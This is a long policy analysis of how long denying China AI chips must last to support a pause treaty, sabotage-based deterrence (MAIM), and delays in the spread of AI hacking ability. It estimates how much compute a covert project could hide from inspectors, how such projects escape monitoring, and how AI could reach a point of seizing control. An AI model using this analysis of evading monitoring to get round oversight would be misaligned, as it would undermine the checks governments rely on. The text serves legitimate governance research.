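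The plan's supplement estimates that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States clear proof. This assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States also carries out its side of the plan well. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as the covert project in the scenario has, before counting the chance that somebody discovers the project later.

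In the earlier estimates of research speed, progress rose with about the square root of compute, so a covert project would take much longer with less compute. If the world's developers needed one year and 100 million H100-equivalents to get from automated coding to AI that could seize control, a covert project with 1/200 of that compute would need roughly 14 years (√200).

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Share of the world's compute | Basis | Years needed |
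|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | Low end of the supplement's range | 22 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | The scenario | 14 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | The supplement's median | 8 |
| 3 million | 1.5% | Astral Codex Ten | 6 |

The scenario's figure fits "north of a decade", but the supplement's median doesn't. The square-root rule comes from much smaller differences in compute, so it could be well off at these ratios. The calculation also treats all the world's developers as one. A single leading company might have only a fifth of that compute, which would cut the figures in the last column by more than half. However, a covert project would need replacement chips. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion of the plan thinks most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a 14-year project would have to replace nearly all its hardware twice while auditors watched every factory.

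The biggest risk to the estimate is a new method that needs far less compute. Some researchers think a human brain does the equivalent of about one petaflop (a million billion operations) per second, which a single H100 can match. By that comparison, a million hidden chips would be more than enough for anyone who worked out how to build a brain-like AI. According to the plan, however, developers with far less compute than the leaders have rarely made such sudden leaps.

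Denial affects all these figures before anyone signs an agreement. American officials can trace chips from Nvidia through its customers, but they have no such records for smuggled chips or for those SMIC makes for Huawei. Huawei plans to produce 910C chips equivalent to about 360,000 H100s in 2026, so hiding one year's production would provide most of the scenario's covert project. If Chinese memory makers enabled Huawei to quadruple its output, hiding one year's production would provide about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, close to the supplement's median. Looser controls in the years before an agreement would therefore make the agreement less safe.

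### What happens if the deal collapses?

Astral Codex Ten considers the deal's collapse the biggest danger of going too slowly. The timing of a collapse also matters. If the deal broke down in 2032, the coalition could again withhold chipmaking tools, and China would probably still struggle to make advanced chips in volume without them. By 2038, China would probably have its own immersion DUV machines and perhaps its own EUV machines, leaving the coalition little to withhold.

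Keeping the ban on EUV machines for as long as possible after signing would help, even while China received finished chips in inspected data centres. This is Thompson's proposal again, and it makes more sense with inspectors present, because they can monitor the chips while the ban preserves the threat of a renewed shortage. China might well refuse to sign on those terms.

Plan A has another safeguard, called mutually assured compute destruction. According to Hamamoto, China would put its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would put its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each side would try to seize the other's centres nearby, but the owner would destroy them first, so neither side would gain a usable lead by leaving the deal.

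The safeguard must control a vast amount of compute, because the scenario has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, 300 times as many as in 2029. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that this piles up "dry tinder". Regulation keeps the chips away from dangerous research, but companies could quickly switch them over if the rules lapsed. By the same square-root rule, a race that would have taken a year in 2029 would take about three weeks in 2034.

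### When dangerous training fits on a small cluster

Inspectors can find a data centre the size of a town, but not a few racks of chips in a university basement. As algorithms improve, dangerous training will need fewer chips, until nobody can enforce an agreement that relies on finding them. According to Astral Codex Ten, that point could be a few decades away.

How long denial must last depends on the smallest cluster that inspectors track and on how fast algorithms improve. Plan A's declarations cover clusters down to about 2,800 H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The table assumes that a dangerous training run first becomes possible in 2030 and needs 10 million H100-equivalents.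 It gives the number of years until a dangerous run of the same length fits below each threshold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Below 2,800 H100-equivalents | Below 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 3-fold | 7.4 | 12 |
| 1.5-fold | 20 | 33 |

If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, Plan A's threshold would fail before 2040. Tracking clusters as small as MIRI's researchers propose would add about five years. Keeping Plan A's higher threshold but slowing algorithmic improvement to 1.5-fold a year would add about thirteen. Plan A depends heavily on slowing algorithms. It requires companies to publish nearly all their AI research, partly so that rivals can copy discoveries at once and nobody gains much from making them. It also lets regulators forbid discoveries they consider dangerous.

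MIRI's researchers would ban dangerous research and training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Their agreement has no fixed term, since it is meant to last until AI development can go ahead without risking disasters such as human extinction. That could take decades, so the agreement would benefit even more than Plan A from a low threshold and slow algorithmic progress.

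### Pauses longer than a decade

Several people who discussed Plan A with its authors wanted a longer pause. According to *Plan A* (Larsen 2026), nobody has worked out a competing plan in comparable detail, so the durations in the table are mostly rough judgements.

| Proposal | Length of pause | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | About 10 years | Inspection, published research and slower algorithms |
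| Restricted chip supply ("Plan A*") | 15 to 30 years | Far fewer new chips |
| Plan S | More than 25 years | A ban on frontier training and on research into better algorithms |
| MIRI researchers' agreement | Until development is safe | Caps on training, monitored chips and a ban on dangerous research |

In Plan S, the United States and China lead a global moratorium on frontier AI development that covers 99% of AI compute and every advanced chip factory by the end of 2030. Companies keep running existing models, and progress falls to a tenth of its earlier pace or less. Plan A expresses some sympathy for this approach and says it might be the better plan. It still favors its own strategy because even a well-run Plan S is expected to collapse "within a decade or so", according to Hamamoto, and alignment researchers would have learned less in the meantime without more capable AI to study.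 If Plan S did collapse that early, the pause would fall well short of its 25-year goal.

In the AI Futures Project's discussion, the 15-to-30-year estimate comes from someone who worked on *AI 2040* and would rather restrict chips than algorithms. In this person's view, governments know how to control factories and machines but are bad at policing ideas. Researchers also use chips to test ideas, so a shortage would slow progress on algorithms too.

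The estimate depends on that second effect being strong. Suppose that superintelligence requires 1,000 times more effective compute than today's best AI, and that the number of chips stays fixed. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, they alone would supply that gain in 6.3 years. For the pause to last 15 years, the rate of improvement would have to fall to about 1.6-fold a year, and for 30 years, to about 1.3-fold. It could fall that far if most progress in algorithms comes from experiments on ever larger numbers of chips. Another participant puts that share at around 90% but doesn't show how they reached the figure.

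A more drastic version, proposed in the same AI Futures Project discussion, would have the United States, its allies and China destroy many of their AI chips, advanced factories and EUV machines, along with the equipment for building more. The teams that know how to build them would disperse. If the agreement then failed, rebuilding the supply chain and training frontier AI again would take 10 to 20 years. This raises R from about one year to between 10 and 20, so the pause would outlast the agreement by a decade or more.

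One of Plan A's authors answered that a covert project would be more dangerous in such a world. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips matters little when everyone else has hundreds of millions, but it could make its owner the world leader once everyone else has destroyed theirs. The proponent replied that spies would have a better than 70% chance of finding the project, and that governments willing to blow up their own EUV machines would probably bomb it. A secret superintelligence would also have no robot factories or big data centres to take over. This seems right if governments would go that far, but they won't yet let inspectors into data centres and are a long way from demolishing TSMC.

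### What a late agreement can't recover

Control over an AI model can be lost permanently. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that the best open models fit on a portable drive. Once a company releases such a model, or a thief copies one, no treaty can recover the copies. Inspectors could limit how many chips run them, but the copies would remain if the treaty failed.

Published training methods also stay known, and any covert project can use them. Plan A therefore favours progress through bigger data centres, which a government can switch off. But it also requires companies to publish their research, which would give covert projects new methods to use. A critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion points out that new techniques might also make open models that people have already downloaded dangerously capable.

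Chips are easier to recover. In the scenario, officials can't trace about 1% of the chips sold, but they later find half of those with satellite images and offer cash and an amnesty for the rest. Any chips that stay hidden wear out. Chinese skill in building scanners falls between the two. Inspectors can see what a factory makes, but its engineers will still know how to make it, so any substitution that happens before an agreement is permanent.

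A pause should therefore start before AI can do most AI research. After that point, algorithms improve quickly and a small covert project can do much more with its chips. Plan A sets its deal about a year before AI automates coding and says an earlier one would be safer still. But a November forecast by the same authors predicts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, two years before the deal. If that is correct, keeping to the original date would mean negotiating during the race the deal was supposed to prevent. The two governments would have to rely on the crude first-year measures, because the better monitoring devices wouldn't be ready.

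### Would either government accept it?

American critics object that a pause helps China. If everyone had to stop at the level of today's best American model, Chinese developers would catch up. Under Plan A, dozens of companies around the world would reach the frontier too. If the deal then collapsed, many developers could build superintelligence instead of one or two.

Plan A answers that by 2040 lie detectors and better monitoring would make everyone very confident that no covert project existed. That addresses cheating but not the loss of the US lead, which the plan gives up on purpose. The loss is smaller than it sounds, because the lead is only about seven months and any slowdown for safety would use it up anyway. But if the agreement collapsed after ten years, the United States would have neither a lead nor a chokepoint, which is a real drawback of a long agreement.

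Washington may also refuse to open its data centres. Hamamoto writes that negotiations fail in two of the scenario's other branches because China insists on checking American compliance for itself and the Americans won't admit Chinese inspectors. Monitoring devices that prove only that no forbidden training is taking place would make it easier to agree, since inspectors wouldn't need to see the models. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a government that really believed in superintelligence would probably take over the AI companies before making a deal with China, while one that didn't believe in it would see no reason for a deal.

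Algorism calls Plan A the best published blueprint but argues that its weakest link is conduct, not technology. A story in the AI Futures Project's discussion shows how conduct could undermine the plan without any secret data centre. An Indian company publishes a vague paper on a training method that supposedly makes its AI more pleasant to use, but academics suspect that the method also makes it smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it acts, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. Nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over one paper. The storyteller doubts that such regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

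Halving the pace of algorithmic progress would still help. If algorithms would otherwise improve 3-fold a year, they would improve about 1.7-fold instead. By the earlier calculation, it would then take about 15 years for dangerous training to fit below Plan A's threshold, which is enough for a ten-year pause but not for a 25-year one. Romeo Dean, who also co-wrote the plan, has conceded that publishing research won't slow algorithmic progress enough and that most of the slowdown must come from regulation.

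China's leaders have their own reasons to hesitate. A critic in the same discussion notes that the plan would make ordinary Chinese people far richer but could weaken Xi Jinping and his circle, who would have to sign it. The reply was that if they lose the race to the United States, they risk losing power or even their lives. Each government would also be tempted to build slightly better AI than the treaty allows, even if it considers AI dangerous, because it would keep all of the advantage and bear only part of the risk. Believing that AI is dangerous may get both governments to sign, but they will still need inspections to make each other comply.

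### Does a fading chokepoint make China sign or wait?

China might sign a pause agreement because it is losing the AI race. It has 10 to 12.5% of combined US and Chinese compute, and Astral Codex Ten argues that an enforced tie would suit it. But the chokepoint will probably be much weaker by the mid-2030s, so China could negotiate from a stronger position if it waited. Its decision depends on whether it expects the race to be over before then.

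Plan A makes signing attractive by offering China more compute than it has now. The United States would get 35% of the world's compute, China 20% and everyone else 45%, according to Hamamoto. China's share of the two countries' total would rise to 36%. Suppose, for illustration, that a China which waited until it had its own chips would get 50%, and that a China which lost the race first would get nothing. If p is Beijing's estimate of the chance that it loses the race first, waiting is worth

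(1 − p) × 50%

and signing is better when that is less than 36%, so when p is above about 27%. If the offer were only today's share, say 11%, Beijing would sign only with p above 78%. A generous offer therefore does a great deal to bring China in, and tighter controls have a less certain effect. They raise p by keeping China further behind, but they may also bring forward the date when China has its own chips, which lowers it.

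Beijing's forecast of A matters even more. If Beijing accepted the AI Futures Project's dates, it would put p close to 100% and sign almost any deal that offered China a share. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, so if Beijing agreed with them, it would put p below 25% and wait.

China's behaviour in 2026 seems to fit the second view better. A government that expected to lose the race within two or three years would have wanted every H200 it could get, but Beijing turned most of them away to help Chinese chipmakers. Distrust of American supply could also explain the refusals. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion thinks that Chinese leaders, like American ones, still treat AI as merely an important economic and military technology. That may be changing, since fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the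 agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi by September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

American leverage is greatest while Beijing believes that dangerous AI is close but can't yet make the chips itself. Washington therefore has reason to make its offer in the next few years, because it will have much less to trade after the mid-2030s. But delivering the chips gives up that leverage, since they are hard to get back from an uninspected Chinese data centre. The coalition should release them in stages, and only into data centres that inspectors are already monitoring.

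## How long must denial last to support deterrence by sabotage?

Deterrence by sabotage can work even if China has all the chips it wants, so it doesn't require denial to last any minimum number of years. It does require AI projects on both sides to stay large enough to find and fragile enough to sabotage. They will probably stay that way for two to six years after a bid for AI dominance first becomes possible. After that, better algorithms, scattered computing and protected sites will make them too hard to find or sabotage, even if the Netherlands is still refusing to sell China lithography scanners.

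### What MAIM proposes

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes deterrence by sabotage. If a state builds superintelligence, it endangers every other state if it loses control of it, and may be able to disarm them if it keeps control. Its rivals have a reason to stop the project in either case, and the state knows this. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

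The threatened response escalates in steps. A state would start with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the other side a chance to back down.

A nuclear power deters by threatening to retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state would sabotage a rival's project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that the saboteur doesn't have to be identifiable, because the risk of losing the project deters the rival whoever causes the loss. They suggest as a red line an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research entirely on their own and each generation builds the next.

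To keep the standoff stable, governments would explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, leave them unhardened against attack and let each other check what goes on inside. The strategy also includes keeping AI chips and models from terrorists and making more advanced chips in the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold only "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. In the test's terms, N is a few years and A is the date when a recursion becomes possible.

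### Would China act, and would Washington yield?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and splits the argument into three claims.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | 70% | Its nuclear weapons might still protect it |
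| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | China may fear escalation or expect to catch up |
| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | Washington may think China is bluffing, or move its projects out of reach |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25% chance of success. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down, which is uncomfortably close to 25%. These are one person's estimates, and the claims are not independent. If Washington expected to yield eventually, it might not race openly.

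Six months may sound like a modest delay, but the American lead is only about seven.

The threat also depends on what leaders believe. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would push a state to attack first. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, takes from it that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect most policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, reports that Chinese experts mostly see no moment of decisive disadvantage approaching. Beijing's refusal of most H200s in 2026 fits that account. If that account is right, China isn't yet deterring anyone, and will start to do so only when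 it is frightened enough that it might attack.

### Can a rival tell when to act?

Jason Ross Arnold doubts it, and gives four reasons in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025):

- Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025.
- A breakthrough could come faster than an intelligence agency can confirm it.
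- Many companies at many sites do the work, so there is a great deal to watch.
- Spying is itself provocative, because an agent who learns how far a project has got can also steal from it.

A government could therefore mistake a national cloud-computing scheme for a bid for dominance, or miss a real bid. Suppose that missing a real bid would cost it ten times as much as a needless attack. If p is the chance that the bid is real, attacking looks better once

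10p > 1 − p

which is any p above 9%. So a government that was 90% sure its rival was harmless would still have a reason to attack. The rival can do the same sum, which gives it a reason to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also say that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They deny that deterrence needs an exact red line. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out. If talks fail, the other side would learn from an early, mild act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

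The first reply is true but makes MAIM no more reliable. The second has some support from 2026, when Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew over several months. But a steady rise offers no obvious moment to act. Even with its access to Anthropic, METR could give only a wide range for the company's speed-up, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), points out that states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win access to each other's data centres, but without that access they can't tell when to carry out the threat. Abecassis would set the trigger for sabotage much earlier, at advanced chip factories or at the concentration of chips in data centres. Outsiders can see both, and the chokepoint would help because a few suppliers know who is buying. But the United States has far more compute than China,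 so Washington is unlikely to propose a fixed limit on concentration, which would restrict American companies first.

### How long will projects stay exposed?

Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the size of today's projects. A leading developer needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so big and hot that they are hard to bury.

Rising algorithmic efficiency would matter little in an open race, because a small hidden project would have to beat much larger competitors that use the same algorithms. If MAIM works, however, those competitors all stop short of a recursion. The hidden project then only has to reach a fixed level, as it would under a pause, and it needs fewer chips to do so each year.

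Suppose a recursion initially requires 10 million H100-equivalents, and an ordinary commercial data centre can hold 20,000 of them, drawing about 30 megawatts. The table shows how many years would pass before a recursion could fit into one such building, or into ten if the work could be split between them with no loss of efficiency.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | One ordinary data centre | Ten |
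|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| 1.5-fold | 15 | 9.6 |

Splitting work between distant sites slows it down, so the last column is the worst case. If a recursion becomes possible in 2027 or 2028, spies could lose sight of such projects between about 2029 and 2034, unless governments also slow research on algorithms.

Protecting AI infrastructure could end its exposure to sabotage sooner. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening it so that nobody can gain from attacking it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Following this advice would remove the vulnerability MAIM depends on. Mazarr thinks much of that vulnerability is already missing, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets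 in the other without nuclear weapons. That seems too strong for the next few years, since a saboteur would only have to hit enough targets to slow the leading project.

Hendrycks and Khoja observe that hardening takes time and money that a developer would rather spend on research, and that doing it in a hurry would reveal the owner's intentions. But partial hardening could be worse than none. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects could resist cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone. Developers will probably fix their computer security long before they can protect a building from a missile, so the mildest threats will stop working first.

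This puts MAIM at odds with the plan to buy time for alignment research. A lead lasts only if American companies stop China from stealing their models. Delaney notes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want those companies to have less than the highest level of security, so that rivals can monitor their work and cyberattacks still work. The US government could probably keep out criminals while leaving a way in for Chinese intelligence, but then it would have to accept losing most of its lead.

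### How much time does sabotage buy?

There is no record of states sabotaging each other's superintelligence projects, so the nearest evidence comes from nuclear programmes. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when someone targeted the nuclear facilities or materials of a state without nuclear weapons.

| Attack | Estimated delay |
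|---|---|
| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Enough to keep Iraq from having a bomb in 1991, or less than nothing |
| Stuxnet, a computer worm, damages Iranian centrifuges, around 2009 and 2010 | From very little to two years |
| Israeli strike on Iran's nuclear sites, as experts forecast it beforehand | Two to three years |
| Israeli and American strikes on those sites, June 2025 | A few months to two years |

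The Israeli strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor shows how hard such delays are to measure. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making that war easier. But the attack led Iraq to try much harder to build a bomb, and Iraq was close to succeeding when the war interrupted its work. France, which had supplied the reactor, never replaced it, so Iraq turned to secret methods that needed no foreign reactor.

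According to MIRI, Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Officials in the Obama administration thought it had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years, while sceptics pointed out that Iran's output of enriched uranium soon recovered. Hudson Institute's *Iranian Vulnerability* gives the forecast that an attack would delay the programme by two to three years. In it, the former Pentagon official Matthew Kroenig adds that such figures assumed an Israeli attack, not a heavier American one. After the United States attacked, an early intelligence assessment estimated a delay of a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. The day after the bombing, Reuters' *Sneak Bombings, Murdering Scientists Delay but Not Stop Nuke Development* (2025) described it as a test of the common view that attacks can delay a determined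 nuclear programme but not end it.

One act of sabotage therefore delays a project by between zero and three years, and most estimates are under two. AI projects would probably recover at a similar speed or faster. If someone corrupts a training run, the developer can go back to the last good copy, which might mean losing days or weeks of work. Replacing destroyed chips takes perhaps 6 to 12 months, and rebuilding a large site and its power supply takes longer. MIRI adds that in tabletop exercises the two sides often sabotage each other covertly, and both continue developing AI more slowly. Abecassis had yet to see an exercise in which sabotage stopped AI development altogether.

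A saboteur who wants a longer delay has to keep attacking. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute expects that Iran would rebuild in hidden or deeply buried sites after a strike, so the attacker might need to keep striking for months or years. To delay an AI project for five years, a state would need ten attacks if each delayed it by six months, but only three if each delayed it by two years. If every attack had a 5% chance of starting a war, the total risk of war would be about 40% in the first case and 14% in the second.

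The nuclear comparison fails because Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons, while China and the United States both do. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity, though they add that a government might take the risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way. Data centres are already targets in ordinary wars. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but an attack on data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be far more serious.

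### Does denying China chips help or harm?

Denial makes sabotage against China more effective. Suppose an attack destroyed 500,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei would need about 17 months to replace them at its planned 2026 rate of 910C production. An American company could replace the same amount with three weeks of Broadcom's shipments to Google, though it would also have to rebuild the site. As long as the coalition holds, it is therefore much easier to set back Chinese AI by a year than American AI. A shortage of chips also leaves China with fewer large sites for American intelligence to watch.

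But MAIM is supposed to restrain both sides. If an attack does far more harm to China than to the United States, American companies have less to fear from crossing the red line. China could make up for that only by threatening something more drastic.

Denial also gives China more reason to attack early. A country that expects to catch up can wait, and Delaney lists this as one reason China might never resort to sabotage. Delaney also gives the counterargument that China's shortage of compute could leave it uncompetitive even with stolen American models. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a weak rival such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader or stealing its models. More effective denial would move China closer to Russia's position.

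Denial also makes China's compute harder to track. It leaves China with fewer chips in total, but more of them are smuggled or made by SMIC, and nobody outside China can count those. For now, the benefit of fewer chips probably outweighs the loss of visibility, because China's biggest data centres are easy to find. That could change once China can make advanced chips on its own machines.

A coalition could also threaten to cut off a buyer it still supplies with chips, which would be a much safer warning than a cyberattack. Rented computing would suit this purpose best, since the owner keeps the chips and can cut off access at once. The November rule removes most of that option. For deterrence alone, the coalition would do better to let Chinese companies rent chips under supervision, so that it could still cut them off, though this would shorten the lead that the alignment strategy relies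 on.

### How long will the United States depend on Taiwan?

Hendrycks and Khoja list the supply chain among the weak points of AI projects, and say that powerful states could block it for months or years. The United States is vulnerable too, because China could blockade Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and slow every American developer without attacking anything on American soil.

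Denial makes a blockade more tempting because, as Thompson argued, China has less to lose. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. The dangerous period is therefore when the United States still needs Taiwan's chipmaking and China has already lost access to it. That period has begun, and American chipmaking will do more to end it than anything the denial coalition does.

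*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for domestic chipmaking partly for this reason. TSMC has made 4-nanometre chips in Arizona since late 2024, and said in 2025 that about 30% of its most advanced capacity would eventually be there. But plants started now will make little difference to AI models before 2031 or 2032, and American developers would still need high-bandwidth memory from South Korea and packaging from Taiwan. If dangerous AI arrives in 2027 or even 2030, the United States will depend on Taiwan throughout the years when China has the most reason to interfere.

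Ending that dependence would slightly weaken MAIM, since China would lose one of its ways to slow American AI. The trade-off seems worthwhile because American data centres would remain exposed to sabotage, and China could no longer hold back American AI by starting a war over Taiwan.

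## How long must denial last to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading?

Keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading takes a series of delays, each long enough for people to build defences against one new capability. No single delay has to last for years. At present a delay lasts about four to seven months, which is long enough to fix flaws in browsers and cloud services, but too short to fix them in hospital and factory equipment, and much too short to build defences against biological weapons.

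The aim is to keep abilities such as advanced hacking or help with making a pathogen from terrorists, criminals and small states. Hardly any of them could train a leading AI model, with or without export controls. But they only need to run a model that someone else has trained, which takes very few chips. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 320 gigabytes, half the memory of a single server with eight H100s. The threshold in the November rule on rented chips allows about 95 such servers.

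Chip controls therefore do little against these groups directly. They can help by delaying the developers whose models the groups might get hold of.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, also has a plan for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, sums it up in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* as three measures:

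- Governments track where advanced chips are and restrict who gets them.
- Developers lock down the weights of any model that someone could misuse.
- Developers build safeguards into their models, so that the models are less likely to help with an attack.

Tracking chips works much better against a state than against a small group. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose devices attached to AI chips that would prove how the owner has used them. To catch tampering at the factory, inspectors would test a random sample of perhaps one device in 1,000. If someone has tampered with n devices and inspectors sample a share p, the chance of catching at least one is

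1 − (1 − p)^n

That is 63% for a thousand devices, but under 1% for eight. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of compute, but they think the scheme would work anyway because it would cover the most powerful models. However, one compromised device might be enough to copy such a model, which the thief could then run on ordinary chips.

Securing weights is difficult for the same reason, since a single theft is enough. In 2024 Belfield noted that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which would probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Safeguards depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and nobody can monitor what it does on a private computer.

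Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states whose AI regulation passed international inspection could import the best chips. Governments would begin with a chip registry and add audits later. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, which would be too late to contain a capability that spreads in six months.

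The Knight First Amendment Institute objects to such regimes because nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. AI is more like this imaginary case because algorithmic improvements keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

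### What a delay is for

Toner agrees that AI could soon help terrorists kill thousands or millions of people, but she objects to trying to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities indefinitely. She thinks this would fail and would require invasive surveillance. She would treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an adaptation buffer, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. The delay achieves nothing unless they use it to build defences.

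The buffer can be longer than the technical lag, because defenders can start as soon as they clearly see a capability coming. If L is the lag, F is the warning before the capability appears and D is the time needed to build defences and get them into use, the defences are ready in time if

L + F ≥ D

If the lag is six months, a defence that takes 18 months requires a year of warning. Toner therefore recommends better forecasting as well as modest delays, such as keeping the newest models private for a while. Testing how much a model helps a novice with biology is one way to get that warning.

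*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued for building defences. It points out that limiting the spread of AI gets harder as more companies learn to build it, and also blocks harmless uses. The paper proposes reducing the damage that a given capability does once it has spread.

Toner concedes that her approach might fail if AI advances very fast. If a new dangerous capability appeared every two months and each took six months to defend against, defenders would be working on three at once, possibly during an economic or political crisis. Long denial would not solve this problem, because fast progress also makes each capability cheaper to copy.

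### How long is the buffer?

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. The second test simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI is less confident in the second result because it has fewer tests of that kind.

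| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models in hacking, January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | The same, for two open-weight models of 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models in hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight and closed models in general ability, May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Models that fit on a consumer graphics chip and the best models, August 2025 | 12 or less |

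The October figure comes from *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026), which uses an index that Epoch AI built from many hacking tests. The figure suggests that the gap has stopped shrinking, although the two groups use different tests.

The last row, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, matters most for the smallest groups. Within a year of a developer needing a large data centre to reach some level of performance, a person with a good gaming computer can match it. Controls on advanced chips don't affect that person. But the one-year figure is itself more than a year old and covers general performance, so it may not hold for long hacking operations.

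Capabilities also get cheaper as they spread. AISI paid about $85 per attempt at the network attack with Anthropic's models of late 2025 and early 2026. It estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, although V4 Pro didn't get as far. A criminal who can afford a hundred attempts can use a model that sometimes fails.

### Why one Chinese release ends the buffer for everyone

The buffer ends when the first developer with the capability publishes its weights. Suppose each developer at that level has an 80% chance of keeping its weights private for a year, independently of the others. The buffer then has an 80% chance of lasting the year with one developer, 33% with five, and 11% with ten. If a Chinese company published the weights of an equally capable model, the buffer would end even if every American company had kept its own private.

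Anything that slows the Chinese developers of open-weight models, such as denying China chips, lengthens the buffer against criminals in every country, including China.

Persuading Chinese developers to wait could add as much time. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said the model was good enough at hacking that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. Only selected security partners had access in the meantime, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Waiting six months instead of two weeks would have added five and a half months to the buffer. To gain the same time through chip controls, the coalition would have had to cut Z.ai's compute by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9, if the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold to 10-fold a year.

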